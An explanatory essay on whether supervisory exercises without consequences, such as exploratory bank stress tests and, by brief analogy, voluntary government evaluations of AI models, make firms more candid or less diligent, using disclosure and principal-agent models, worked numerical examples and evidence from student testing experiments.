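# Candour and effort of firms in supervisory exercises without consequences, from bank stress tests to voluntary AI evaluations

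## What an exercise without consequences is, and the two claims about it

A consequence-free exercise is a test that a supervisor runs on firms after promising them that the results will not lead to penalties or new constraints. Central banks have used such exercises, or ones close to them, to study risks that nobody yet measures well, such as climate change and cyberattacks. Some claim that the promise leads firms to admit weaknesses they would otherwise hide, while others claim that it leads them to do little work and submit poor material.

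The question also arises for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of them voluntarily let public bodies such as CAISI (the US Commerce Department's testing centre) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test their models. These bodies need the developer's consent, and much of the information they rely on is known only to the developer, so they too have to decide how serious the consequences of a result should be.

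### Supervisors, capital and stress tests

A financial supervisor is a public body that tries to keep banks, insurers and similar firms from failing in ways that would hurt their customers or the economy. Its staff read the firms' figures, question their managers and visit their offices, and they can order a firm to change how it runs its business. The Bank of England supervises firms in Britain through its Prudential Regulation Authority, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the larger banks of the euro area, and the Federal Reserve is one of several supervisors in the United States.

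Much of a supervisor's power over a bank comes through capital, the part of the bank's funding that can absorb losses. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which the bank does not have to repay if it is lost, whereas it must repay depositors in full. A capital requirement sets the minimum capital a bank must hold as a percentage of its assets, weighted by risk. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) divides the American requirement into a minimum of 4.5 per cent for every large bank, a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5 per cent, and at least 1 per cent more for banks whose failure would disrupt the world's financial system. For a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point is $1 billion that it must raise from shareholders or retain from profits, and banks generally prefer a lower requirement.

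The size of the stress capital buffer depends partly on a stress test, which estimates a firm's losses in a severe scenario that the supervisor chooses. The supervisor usually gives many banks the same scenario at once so that it can compare them, which the Bank of England calls a concurrent stress test. The ECB's *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) describes how a hypothetical recession reduces a bank's capital. Borrowers default, so the bank has to set money aside for bad loans. Its funding costs rise, its fee income falls, its trading positions lose value, and it loses more than usual to fraud or system failures. The ECB reported that 96 banks projected losses of €628 billion over three years in the 2025 test, up from €548 billion in the 2023 test, though their capital fell by less than in 2023 because they had started out more profitable.

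### From scenario to result

The process for the EU-wide stress test, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates every two years, is unusually well documented. The process in the draft rules for the next round, in the EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), differs little from the one in its *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2024).

The ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, write the scenario. Each bank then uses its own models to apply the scenario to its balance sheet as of a fixed date. Its submission consists of the projected losses, entered in a common set of templates, and notes on how it calculated them.

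The rules limit what the bank can assume. It must assume that its balance sheet keeps the same size and mix for three years, so it cannot claim that it would have sold the bad loans in time. It may not project a rise in net interest income in the adverse scenario. It may not count on more than 80 per cent of its recent average revenue from trading clients, and it must project its fee income using growth rates it is given. Each of these rules prevents the bank from choosing a flattering assumption, but it still has many opportunities to do so, above all in the models of how many borrowers default and how much the bank then recovers.

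The supervisor then checks and challenges each submission before accepting it, a stage called quality assurance. Supervisors validate the data, review the models and send back questions. The timetable has three submission dates, so a bank can correct its own errors or accept the supervisor's objections. In 2025 the ECB also sent staff on short visits to banks during this stage, and it looked especially closely at how conservative the submissions were.

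Finally, the EBA publishes the results for each bank, and supervisors use them in the bank's annual review, the SREP. The test has no pass mark. Instead, the ECB uses the results to set "Pillar 2 guidance", the capital it expects a bank to hold on top of its formal requirements. It sorts banks into buckets by how far their capital ratio falls at its lowest point, and the supervisors who know the bank then adjust the guidance, normally within the bucket's range. A bank that loses more capital in the test should generally expect higher guidance.

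Supervisors differ in how much they rely on the firm's own estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) runs its own models on data that banks supply, mostly in their regular reports, so an American bank can influence the outcome through its data and its actual holdings but not through its modelling. British banks submit their own results, but in *Stress testing the UK banking system*, the guidance for its 2021 test, the Bank of England warned that its staff would make their own assessment and that final results might differ from those submissions. The less a supervisor can work out for itself, the more it depends on the firm's honesty and diligence. That dependence is probably greatest for new kinds of risk, where the supervisor has no tested model, and supervisors tend to choose exercises without capital consequences for these risks.

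### What a supervisor can take off the table

The Bank of England runs both kinds of test. Under its approach for 2025 onwards, it expects to run a Bank Capital Stress Test every other year, publish each bank's result and use the results when setting capital buffers. It also runs exploratory exercises. It is likely to publish their results only in aggregate, and will use them to inform its own assessments, wider policy and how banks manage their risks. The climate exercise of 2021 to 2022, the CBES, was exploratory, and the Bank promised not to use it to set capital requirements.

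A supervisor can remove three consequences more or less by its own decision. It can keep capital requirements unchanged and leave firms' names out of what it publishes. It can also forgo enforcement, meaning that it will not fine a firm, restrict its business or order it to act because of the result.

These do not have to go together. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that its Board voted in February 2026 to leave existing stress capital buffers in place until 2027 while it reviewed public comments on its models. That summer's test results therefore changed no bank's capital requirement, but the Federal Reserve still published figures for each of the 32 banks, so a poor result could still damage a bank's reputation.

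The ECB has made something like the opposite choice in the tests of particular risks that it runs between the EU-wide rounds. According to its *Stress tests* page, it publishes the results in aggregate. Its 2024 test of how banks recover from a cyberattack did not directly affect their capital guidance, and its 2026 test on geopolitical risk was not meant to either. The 2026 test was a "reverse" test, in which the ECB specified the damage and each bank had to work out what events would cause it. The ECB published the lessons that September in *Preparing for the unknown* (2026).

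Both tests could still affect capital indirectly. They were to feed into the SREP qualitatively, and the ECB explained in its answers on the 2025 test that qualitative findings influence a bank's binding capital requirement. A bank that did badly in the cyber test could not be sure that its capital requirement would be unaffected, so on a strict definition these were low-consequence rather than consequence-free exercises.

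### What it cannot take off the table

Other consequences are beyond the supervisor's power to waive, or at least to waive completely.

Supervisors remember what they read in a firm's submission, and they will often be supervising the same firm next year. Even if they don't cite the submission, once they know that a bank has a problem with its office loans, they will ask about them. The ECB gave each bank individual feedback after the cyber test and said that supervisors would follow up.

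An exercise can also lead to later rules. A supervisor runs an exploratory exercise to learn where the dangers lie, and will probably use what it learns. In *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021), the Bank of England ruled out capital requirements but reserved the right to let submissions inform its supervisory policy and its policy for the whole system. A firm that reports large losses may therefore help justify a rule that binds it years later.

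Information can also leak. A promise of confidentiality covers what the supervisor chooses to publish, but it does not bind a hacker or a disgruntled employee, and a parliamentary inquiry may be able to override it.

Lawsuits are perhaps the hardest consequence to deal with, because the claim belongs to a third party. A shareholder or customer who sues after a loss will want to show what the firm knew and when, and a frank submission is a dated record of that. The law may shield correspondence with a supervisor to some extent, but the firm also keeps the underlying analysis in its own files.

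The stakes, meaning what a firm can gain or lose from its result, therefore never fall to zero. A supervisor's promise of no consequences lowers them, but how much depends on which consequences the promise covers and whether the firm believes it.

### Candour, effort and gaming

Candour means telling the supervisor about the weaknesses the firm knows of, without playing them down. Effort is the staff, time, data and analysis the firm puts into finding the answer. The two are easy to confuse because a lack of either can lead to a bad submission.

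Suppose a supervisor asks four banks with identical loans to office landlords how much each would lose on those loans if office prices fell by 40 per cent. The true answer is about £900 million, but the property valuations on file are six years old, and the standard model gives £500 million when an analyst uses them.

- Careful and frank: Ash Bank spends three months revaluing the buildings, arrives at £900 million, and reports it, with a list of the buildings it could not value.
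- Careful and guarded: Birch Bank does the same work and reaches the same figure. It puts the £900 million in a paper for its board and sends the supervisor the £500 million from the standard model.
- Careless and frank: Cedar Bank gives the job to one analyst for a week. It reports £500 million and adds that the valuations are old and that nobody has checked them.
- Careless and guarded: Elm Bank also gives one analyst a week and reports £500 million. Its covering note describes a thorough review of the properties, and leaves out a loan officer's warning that the valuations are out of date.

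Three of the four banks have submitted the same number, so the supervisor cannot tell from the figure that Birch is withholding a better one, that Cedar's is a guess, or that Elm's is a disguised guess. Ash is now the outlier, and a supervisor who compared only the four results would conclude that the bank which did everything right had the riskiest loans. If capital requirements depended on the result, Ash would have to hold more capital because it had done the exercise properly. Demanding more analysis would help with Cedar but not with Birch, which has already done the analysis.

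Gaming is work that improves the reported result without improving what the result is meant to measure. Suppose Birch moves its worst office loans into an outside fund a week before the test's balance-sheet date, having agreed to take them back in January. Its projected loss drops, but its real risk hardly changes. The transfer may take a team of lawyers a month, but their work does not count as effort because none of it goes into finding out the answer. Gaming does not require concealment either. If the rules allowed the transfer, Birch could describe it openly in its notes and the headline figure would still be misleading. A firm can also hide a weakness without gaming, by leaving it out.

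### The two claims

With these terms the two views become claims that evidence could bear out or refute.

The candour claim is that a firm will tell the supervisor more of what it already knows, and slant it less, when it expects no penalty than when the same result would count against it.

The effort claim is that, for equally hard questions, a firm will put less staff, time, data and analysis into its answer when the result has no consequences, and will know less at the end.

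Both claims are about how the same firm behaves under two different sets of rules. A thin submission to an exercise without consequences is therefore weak evidence, by itself, for the effort claim. Such exercises tend to cover new and difficult questions, and the firm might have done no better with its capital at stake.

Both claims can be true, since one concerns how much firms disclose of what they know and the other how much they find out. Whether the supervisor gains from lowering the stakes then depends on which effect is larger. In the simplest case, a firm has *N* weaknesses, finds a share *e* of them, and reports a share *c* of those it finds, so the supervisor learns of *N* × *e* × *c*. With penalties, a hypothetical firm with 20 weaknesses finds 16 and reports half of those, so the supervisor learns of eight. If removing the penalties made the firm report everything it found, the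 supervisor would learn more only if the firm still found more than eight. In general, the supervisor learns more only if candour (*c*) rises by a larger factor than effort (*e*) falls.

The sum leaves out differences between weaknesses and the possibility that candour and effort may depend on each other. The weaknesses a firm can report after little work are mostly ones that somebody on its staff already knew about, so an exercise with high candour and low effort will tend to bring out familiar problems and miss those nobody has looked for. A firm that expects to have to hand over whatever it finds, and to suffer for it, also has a reason not to look. For such a firm, a promise it believed could raise both effort and candour, which would make the effort claim false.

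## The case that removing stakes makes firms franker

The argument for the candour claim has four steps:

1. A firm knows of weaknesses in its own business that its supervisor cannot see.
2. Admitting one of them is expensive if the supervisor responds with a penalty, such as a higher capital requirement.
3. A promise not to penalise the result lowers that expense.
4. The firm will therefore admit more of what it knows.

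Aviation regulators reason in much the same way when they let pilots report their own mistakes without punishment.

The argument's first step, that firms know their weaknesses better than supervisors do, is easiest to accept for new kinds of risk. Baudino (2026), in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, a review for the Bank for International Settlements, notes that authorities may be less able than firms to work out how to contain novel or very technical vulnerabilities. But firms can also know less about themselves than an outsider would expect. Tarullo (2024), a former Federal Reserve governor, recalls in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* that during the first American stress test, in 2009, many of the country's largest banks needed days to add up their exposure to a single important counterparty. A bank cannot disclose a figure it has not worked out, even if it is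 promised no consequences, so the argument applies only to weaknesses that firms already know about.

*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), a speech by another Federal Reserve governor, illustrates the second step. The Federal Reserve had proposed to invite public comment on the models behind its stress test. Barr objected that banks have an incentive to complain about the parts of a model that raise their capital requirements and to keep quiet about the parts that underestimate their risks. If the Federal Reserve responded to such comments, its requirements could only ratchet down. A bank could behave this way without lying, by leaving out the errors in its favour.

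### When a firm gains by revealing a weakness

A firm that knows of a weakness can reveal it or hide it. If it reveals the weakness, it gets the supervisor's advice, worth *A*, and pays a penalty, *R*. If it hides the weakness, the supervisor may find out anyway, with probability *q*, and the firm then pays a penalty *P*. It does better to reveal when

*A* + *q* × *P* ≥ *R*

that is, when the value of the advice plus the expected penalty for being caught is at least the penalty for revealing.

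Supervisors' advice can be useful even to a large bank. *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (Barr, 2023) describes a bank whose 2018 test revealed highly concentrated exposures to its counterparties. Supervisors raised the problem, and the bank promptly reduced the concentration.

Suppose a bank knows that it could not restore its payment system from backups within two days. Advice on fixing this is worth £2 million to the bank, but revealing the problem would cost it £10 million, mostly through extra capital. If the bank says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that the supervisor finds out and the bank pays the same £10 million plus another £10 million for the concealment. The expected penalty for hiding the problem is therefore £4 million. Hiding it also means forgoing the advice, which brings the expected cost to £6 million. That is less than the £10 million cost of revealing the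 problem, so the bank hides it.

Suppose the supervisor then promises that the result will bring no penalty. Revealing the problem still costs the bank something, say £3 million, because supervisors will ask questions and expect repairs. Being caught hiding it now costs £13 million, or £2.6 million in expectation. Losing the supervisor's advice, worth £2 million, raises the expected cost of hiding to £4.6 million. That is more than the cost of revealing the problem, so the bank reveals it.

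This works only because the supervisor kept the penalty for concealment. If it had waived that too, being caught would cost the bank no more than admitting the weakness, and the expected penalty would fall to £0.6 million. Adding the advice would bring the total to £2.6 million, and the bank would go back to hiding the weakness. A supervisor who wants candour should therefore waive the penalty for the weakness but keep the penalty for hiding it.

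Inspection could also have led the bank to reveal the problem, without any promise. If the chance of discovery under the original penalties rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the expected penalty for hiding would be £10 million, and the bank would reveal the problem even though doing so cost it £10 million. The ECB's 2024 cyber test combined the two methods. Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Disciplining digital risk* how all 109 banks answered a 395-item questionnaire about themselves, while supervisors checked the answers of 28 banks directly and made them restore critical systems from backups. A bank in that smaller group would have struggled to pass off a broken backup as a working one. But a supervisor can only run such a check if it knows what to look for, and with a new kind of risk it often doesn't. The case for lowering the penalty is therefore strongest for risks that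 supervisors can't inspect well.

### Silence as bad news

One objection is that firms will reveal their weaknesses even when the supervisor penalises them, because staying silent looks worse. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed this argument for sellers who know the quality of their goods.

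In a simple example, four banks know that they would lose £200 million, £400 million, £600 million and £900 million in the same scenario, and each can prove its figure or say nothing. If all four say nothing, the supervisor assumes that each would lose the average, £525 million. The two banks with the smallest losses then do better by proving their figures. The average for the remaining two is £750 million, so the bank with £600 million proves its figure too, and the supervisor can infer the last bank's loss from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked fully in practice, the supervisor could keep every penalty and still learn every bank's losses, so it would gain nothing by promising no penalties.

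The reasoning holds only if the supervisor is sure that the silent bank has a figure to report. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that when outsiders are unsure of this, firms with bad enough news can stay silent and pass for firms that know nothing. Birch Bank, which did the work and withheld the answer, could therefore be mistaken for a bank like Cedar Bank, which never did the work.

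Firms in the CBES could very plausibly claim ignorance. *It's the risk management, stupid!* (Kashyap, 2022), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, reported that every respondent had left something incomplete for lack of information. Lenders rarely knew, for example, how energy-efficient the properties they lent against were, or where their borrowers' suppliers were located. Most of these gaps were probably real, but among so many, a bank that withheld an unwelcome answer would have been hard to spot. Unravelling should work better for ordinary loans, where the supervisor already holds much of the data and knows what a bank ought to be able to calculate. As an objection to the candour claim, it is therefore weakest in the areas where supervisors run exploratory exercises.

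### Whether unpenalised talk means anything

Another objection, to the fourth step, is that a firm may say more once talk is free of penalties, but the supervisor may have no reason to believe it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an informed party sends a message that carries no penalty and that nobody can check, and the other party then decides what to do. They found that the amount of information in the message depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

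In the simplest version, a weakness has a severity between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The supervisor wants its response to match the severity, while the bank would like a response 10 points milder. The bank cannot credibly report an exact number, because it would always be tempted to understate it. It can credibly report only whether the severity is above or below 70. If it reports "below", the supervisor responds at the midpoint, 35; if it reports "above", at 85. A bank with a severity of exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is equally far from both, so banks above or below 70 have no reason to misreport. If the bank wants a response 25 or more points milder, it can credibly convey nothing. If it wants a response only 2 points milder, it can credibly distinguish five grades of severity.

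The result that shows free talk can be empty also gives the candour claim some support. A supervisor that gives up its harshest responses may act more as the bank would choose, and more information can then pass between them. This happens only if the promise changes the supervisor's response. If the bank expects the same consequences by another route, it has as much reason to be vague as before.

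In most submissions, supervisors can also check some of the figures and punish false statements. The model best fits the parts that rest on judgement, such as a manager's opinion that the bank's controls are adequate.

### What strong rewards crowd out

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, offer a different reason for lowering the stakes, based on how people divide their time. In their model an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure some well and others badly or not at all. Putting more effort into one task makes it harder to work on the others, so a large bonus for the measured task pulls effort away from the rest. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better to pay a flat salary, even though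 it could measure and reward part of the job.

Supervisors can very precisely compare the losses that banks project in a stress test. They have no comparable measure of how hard a bank looked for problems outside the scenario, or how fully it described the flaws in its models. When capital requirements depend on the projected loss, a bank has a reason to move analysts from those tasks to the projection. In 2023 Barr raised the related concern that banks may invest less in their own risk management if a test covers the same risks every year. Some of the work on the projection may also be gaming, like the short-term hedges that Barr said some banks bought to improve their test results.

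Holmström and Milgrom's case for a flat salary depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they like working. Banks have their own reasons to understand their risks, since their shareholders bear the losses. If those reasons are weak, removing the reward for the measured task will free up time but leave banks with little reason to spend it on unmeasured tasks.

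Tarullo and Barr both want to separate the American stress test from capital requirements, but their argument is mostly about the supervisor's behaviour. The Federal Reserve runs its own models, so it depends less on banks' candour than European supervisors do. Tarullo worries that a test that sets capital requirements attracts lobbying and makes the Federal Reserve cautious about changing the test. He argues that without that link, the Federal Reserve could run four or five very different scenarios a year, and could run an extra test early in a crisis without implying that the regular one had been wrong.

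The Federal Reserve has already tried this on a small scale. In 2023 it added a market shock that did not count towards capital, with a milder recession and higher inflation than the main scenario. Barr reported that banks generally lost less under this shock, but that their largest counterparties were different, which the main scenario alone would not have revealed.

Both proposals would keep some stakes. They would raise fixed capital requirements to make up for ending the link between test results and capital requirements, and the Federal Reserve could still order an individual bank to hold more capital if the tests helped expose an unusual risk. Under Barr's proposal, the Federal Reserve would also keep publishing each bank's results.

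### The reasons supervisors give

Supervisors mostly cite methods and data when they explain why an exercise is exploratory. The Bank of England called the CBES a "learning exercise" because expertise in modelling climate risk was "in its infancy", and it wanted to build up its own skills as well as the firms'. It said it was not publishing individual results because the exercise was exploratory. The ECB (2022) announced its own climate test as a learning exercise "for banks and supervisors alike", with no pass or fail. The Federal Reserve (2022) described its pilot climate exercise, which it ran with six large banks in 2023, as exploratory and without consequences for capital. One of its stated purposes was to learn about the banks' practices and challenges. Baudino finds the same thinking behind cyber tests, which authorities often treat as exploratory because no established framework for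 them exists yet.

These are good reasons not to change capital requirements, whether or not firms become franker. A capital requirement based on a loss figure that nobody trusts would be close to arbitrary.

There are also more practical reasons for removing stakes. In *Interview with Börsen-Zeitung*, Tuominen (2023), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said the cyber test was not meant to raise capital because more capital would not effectively prevent cyber risks. Baudino notes that authorities publish little about such tests, partly to avoid helping attackers.

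A supervisor may also need volunteers. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, under way in 2026, is a voluntary exercise with 46 participants, including banks, pension funds, endowments and alternative asset managers. AIMA, a trade body for alternative asset managers, has published a Q&A that includes an assurance that the exercise does not assess any firm's resilience, capital or compliance. Without such an assurance, some participants might well have stayed away.

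Candour comes up less directly. In *Climate change*, a speech to a university webinar shortly before the CBES began, the Bank of England official Breeden (2021) advised firms, "Don't be afraid to share lessons learned, disclose key assumptions and limitations". This is close to an appeal for candour, but Breeden was addressing everyone who used climate scenarios, and went on to praise an industry forum where firms share good practice. Breeden added that the Bank would put more weight on the CBES questionnaire than on the usual measures of capital, but this was because too much precision would be spurious. Tuominen named finding banks' weak spots as the main objective of the cyber test, which requires banks to be open about them. Neither Breeden nor Tuominen argued that banks would admit more because their capital was safe.

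Supervisors' use of these exercises is therefore poor evidence that they believe removing stakes makes firms franker, let alone that it does. Their main reason for not tying capital requirements to the results, that the methods are immature, is also temporary. Firms can expect supervisors to reconsider once the methods improve, and firms' frank submissions will help improve them. When the CBES began, Jones reported for Reuters that the results would not determine capital requirements "for now".

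Immature methods can also weaken the checking on which candour partly depends. The ECB (2022) said it had made quality assurance in its climate test somewhat less intrusive than in a regular stress test because banks had difficulties with data and the test was essentially a learning exercise. This probably lowered *q*, the chance of catching a bank that hid something, and made it easier for banks to submit work they had put little effort into.

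## The case that firms do little work when nothing is at stake

A firm may hand over what it knows if it is promised no penalty, but the promise gives it no reason to find out more, which is often expensive. To estimate its losses on office loans, a bank may have to revalue hundreds of buildings, repair old records and build a model that it will use only once. Few people can do this work, and the bank is likely to need them for the tests that set its capital requirement.

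Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has one good team of credit modellers, and a regular stress test and an exploratory exercise fall in the same quarter. In the stress test, better evidence about the bank's borrowers might lower its capital requirement by a tenth of a percentage point, or $100 million. If each dollar of capital costs the bank eight cents a year more than borrowed money, that would save $8 million a year. The same work on the exploratory exercise would save nothing, and a manager who assigned the team to it would struggle to justify the choice to shareholders.

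Firms then give the exploratory exercise to whoever is free. That person may be honest, like the analyst at Cedar Bank, but can only warn that the figure is a guess. Collecting many such figures may not help either. If 30 banks run the same standard model on old data, their answers will agree and could all be wrong in the same direction.

### An illustration with 400 firms

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A supervisor oversees 400 firms, and a quarter of them have a serious weakness. No firm knows at the outset whether it is one of them. Each firm chooses the probability *e* that it investigates itself and gets an answer, at a cost of 5*e*². A firm that finds a weakness can repair it before it does damage, which is worth 4 to the firm.

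With stakes, the supervisor imposes a charge of 8, perhaps in extra capital, on any firm that has not proved itself strong. A firm that proves itself strong pays nothing, and a firm that admits a weakness pays 10. A firm that finds a weakness therefore keeps quiet, because silence costs it less than admission. Before investigating, a firm has a 75 per cent chance of turning out strong and saving 8, and a 25 per cent chance of finding a weakness, which is worth 4. An answer is therefore worth, on average,

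0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7

The firm chooses *e* to maximise 7*e* − 5*e*². It adds work until the marginal cost, 10*e*, equals the marginal benefit, 7, so *e* is 0.7.

Without stakes there are no charges, and the only benefit of an answer is the chance to repair a weakness, which is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. The firm stops when 10*e* reaches 1, so *e* is 0.1. It shares everything it finds because it has nothing to lose by doing so.

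| | With stakes | Without stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that do the work | 280 | 40 |
| Strong firms that prove it | 210 | 30 |
| Weak firms that admit it | 0 | 10 |
| Firms that report nothing | 190 | 360 |
| Weak firms among those that report nothing | 100 (53%) | 90 (25%) |
| Weak firms that know they are weak | 70 | 10 |

When the exercise has stakes, no firm tells the supervisor about a weakness. The supervisor learns that 210 firms are sound and that about 53 per cent of the silent ones are weak, but not which ones or what is wrong with them. When it has none, the supervisor learns the state of only 40 firms, a tenth of the total, but ten of those are weak and can explain what is wrong. It learns nothing new about the other 360.

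Which of these is more useful depends on what the supervisor can do next. If it can inspect firms, stakes help it narrow its search. A hundred inspections of silent firms would uncover about 53 weak ones with stakes. Without stakes they would uncover 25, in addition to the ten that came forward. But a supervisor with staff for at most 36 inspections would find more weak firms without stakes. And for a new kind of risk that it can't inspect for, ten detailed admissions may teach it more than the silence of 190 firms.

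Dropping the stakes raises the number of weaknesses found and reported (*N* × *e* × *c*) from zero to ten. That count leaves out the weak firms that find their problem and repair it without telling anyone. There are up to 70 of these with stakes and none without, since all ten firms that find a weakness then report it. If the supervisor cares more about making firms safer than about being well informed, this is a strong argument for keeping the stakes.

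### Disagreement as a reason to work

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) found a similar trade-off in a model where nobody pays a charge. An adviser gathers evidence for a decision-maker. Both want the decision that best fits the facts, but they start with different opinions about the facts. The decision-maker cannot see how hard the adviser looks. The adviser can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

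An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder than a like-minded one, partly because it expects the evidence to persuade the decision-maker. Suppose a bank thinks it would lose £500 million in some scenario, its supervisor thinks £700 million, and good evidence would halve the gap. In the model, the harm from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error. With the error measured in units of £100 million, the bank expects evidence to cut the harm from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. If they had started £400 million apart, evidence would cut the harm from 16 to 4, a gain of 12, so doubling the disagreement makes persuasion four times as valuable.

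The adviser also works to find evidence to avoid suspicion. The decision-maker knows that an adviser with a different opinion will hold back some evidence against that opinion, so when the adviser presents no evidence, the decision-maker moves further against the adviser's view. Che and Kartik call this response prejudice, though it is rational.

The same disagreement reduces disclosure. A like-minded adviser passes on everything it finds, while one with a different opinion withholds moderately unwelcome evidence. It does pass on very unwelcome evidence, because the facts are then so far from what the decision-maker would assume that the adviser wants the decision changed too. Che and Kartik show that a decision-maker does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who agrees completely, since a small disagreement noticeably increases effort and barely reduces disclosure.

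An exercise without consequences weakens both reasons to work. If the supervisor's conclusions will not affect the bank, the bank gains little by persuading it or easing the supervisor's suspicions. The closest case in Che and Kartik's model is a decision-maker who lets the adviser decide. The adviser then has some reason to look for evidence, because it can use what it finds as it likes, but it also gets its way without any. Che and Kartik find that the second effect, which they call complacency, is larger, so the adviser does less work.

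It is less clear how well this describes banks, which often disagree with supervisors because their interests differ. A bank that wants a low capital requirement whatever the truth is has no particular reason to expect that evidence will help it. When Che and Kartik model an adviser who shares the decision-maker's opinion but has different interests, the adviser is no longer motivated by persuasion, only by the wish to avoid suspicion. In their numerical example, a small difference in interests leaves the decision-maker worse off.

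An adviser works hardest when it wants a particular decision and believes the evidence will support it. An adviser that wants the decision but doubts the evidence will support it works less, and may prefer not to look for evidence. When the result has consequences, the banks that expect to do well would therefore tend to work hardest, but the supervisor may have more to learn from the others.

### Paying students to try

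A supervisor can hardly assign banks at random to tests with and without consequences, so the best measurements of how stakes affect effort come from students. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave tenth-grade students in the United States and Shanghai 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past rounds of PISA, an international assessment that has no personal consequences for the students who take it. Just before the test, a randomly chosen group received $25 in cash, or the equivalent in renminbi, and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The other students were not paid. Nobody knew about the money in advance, so it could affect only the students' effort during the test.

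The money raised American scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions (0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations), depending on the statistical controls. The unpaid Americans averaged about ten correct answers, so the gain was roughly 15 per cent. In Shanghai, unpaid students averaged more than 20. Gneezy and colleagues first tested 280 students there and found a gain of about a quarter of a question, too small to distinguish from chance. They later enlarged the sample to 656 students, as Gneezy (2018) recorded in the trial's registration, and still found no improvement.

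Unpaid American students left many of the later questions blank. Payment raised the response rate in the second half of the test by about 10 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions that students got right, so the paid students did more than guess. But students whose predicted scores were far below the American average gained little, probably because they did not know the mathematics. Higher stakes may likewise not help a bank that lacks the data or expertise to answer a question.

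Differences in effort can also distort comparisons. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that, if the effect carried over to PISA, it would have moved the United States from 36th to about 19th place in mathematics in 2012. A supervisor who compares banks in an exercise without consequences faces the same difficulty, since two banks may report different losses simply because one worked harder on its answer.

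*Differential performance in high vs. low stakes tests* (Schlosser, Neeman and Attali, 2019; earlier version circulated in 2011 as *Rise to the Challenge or Not Give a Damn*) compares the same people's performance when a test counted and when it didn't. The data came from people who took the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, in late 2001. After the real test, candidates could volunteer for an extra section that would not count towards their score. The only reward was $250 for each of the 100 people who did best relative to their real results. The study covers about 8,200 American volunteers, whose sex, ethnicity and real scores closely matched those of American candidates in general.

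In the extra quantitative section, men scored 11.6 percentile points below their real result and women 7.1 points below. In the verbal section, the drops were 10.4 and 6.1 points. Seventeen per cent of the men and 13 per cent of the women spent less than ten of the 45 minutes on the quantitative section. They had done about as well on the real test as everyone else, so a lack of ability does not explain their low effort.

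Everyone took the extra section last, so tiredness may account for part of the fall. This matters less for the differences between groups, which mainly interested Schlosser and colleagues, than for the size of the fall. More than four in five volunteers spent at least ten minutes on the quantitative section, though they had almost nothing to gain.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *Student performance on the Test of Scientific Literacy Skills* (Segarra, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), attaching a low-stakes grade to a test in a university biology course did not change scores. *Myths and realities* (Markle and Wang, 2026) examined a long questionnaire about study habits and attitudes that 4,729 students at ten colleges completed with nothing at stake, and found few signs of careless or slanted answers. Its indicators, such as finishing in less than half the expected time, would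 catch only fairly crude cases. People can also answer questions about themselves without research. A supervisor's question about which manager is responsible for a bank's backups is similar, but estimating how much the bank would lose in a flood takes research.

These results are hard to apply to firms. Gneezy and colleagues kept the money a surprise so that students could not prepare, but most of a bank's effort goes into preparation, so the experiment may understate how much stakes affect a firm. On the other hand, a bank has more reason than the students did to avoid looking careless, because it will face the same supervisor again next year.

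A more serious difference is that the students' money rewarded accuracy. They kept a dollar for each right answer, and a computer did the marking. A bank whose capital requirement depends on a stress test gains from a low loss figure, whether or not the figure is right. The American results are good evidence that rewarding accuracy can make people work harder. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of penalties for bad results, which may lead a bank to put the extra work into flattering assumptions or gaming the test.

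### When stakes deter looking

Stakes can also make a firm less willing to look for risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are, and compares a rule that makes them disclose whatever they learn with a rule that lets them withhold it.

Firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold any bad news they find, which makes investigating less risky. A firm that has not investigated also does worse under this rule, because customers suspect it of hiding something. When disclosure is compulsory, customers take silence to mean that the firm does not know the risk, and they assume that its product is about as dangerous as the average, so ignorance harms the firm less. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for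 society, since compulsory disclosure makes firms reveal more of what they know but leaves them knowing less.

Suppose each of the 400 firms must report whatever it finds, and the supervisor charges 2.5 to a firm that reports nothing. That is the average of what strong and weak firms owe. Looking then gives a firm a 75 per cent chance of saving 2.5 and a 25 per cent chance of paying 7.5 more. These cancel out, leaving only the value of repairing a weakness, so *e* is 0.1, as it was without stakes. If a firm that reported nothing instead paid nothing, looking would bring a 25 per cent chance of gaining 4 from the repair but paying 10 for admitting the weakness, and no other benefit. Firms would not look, so *e* would be zero. Removing the penalty for an admitted weakness would then raise *e* to 0.1.

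Firms did so much work in the original illustration mainly because of the charge of 8 on those that could not prove themselves strong. With that charge in place, a duty to report would reduce *e* only from 0.7 to 0.65. The effort claim therefore depends heavily on whether a firm is penalised for not having looked for weaknesses. A supervisor who penalises only the firms that report weaknesses can get less work from firms than one who penalises nobody.

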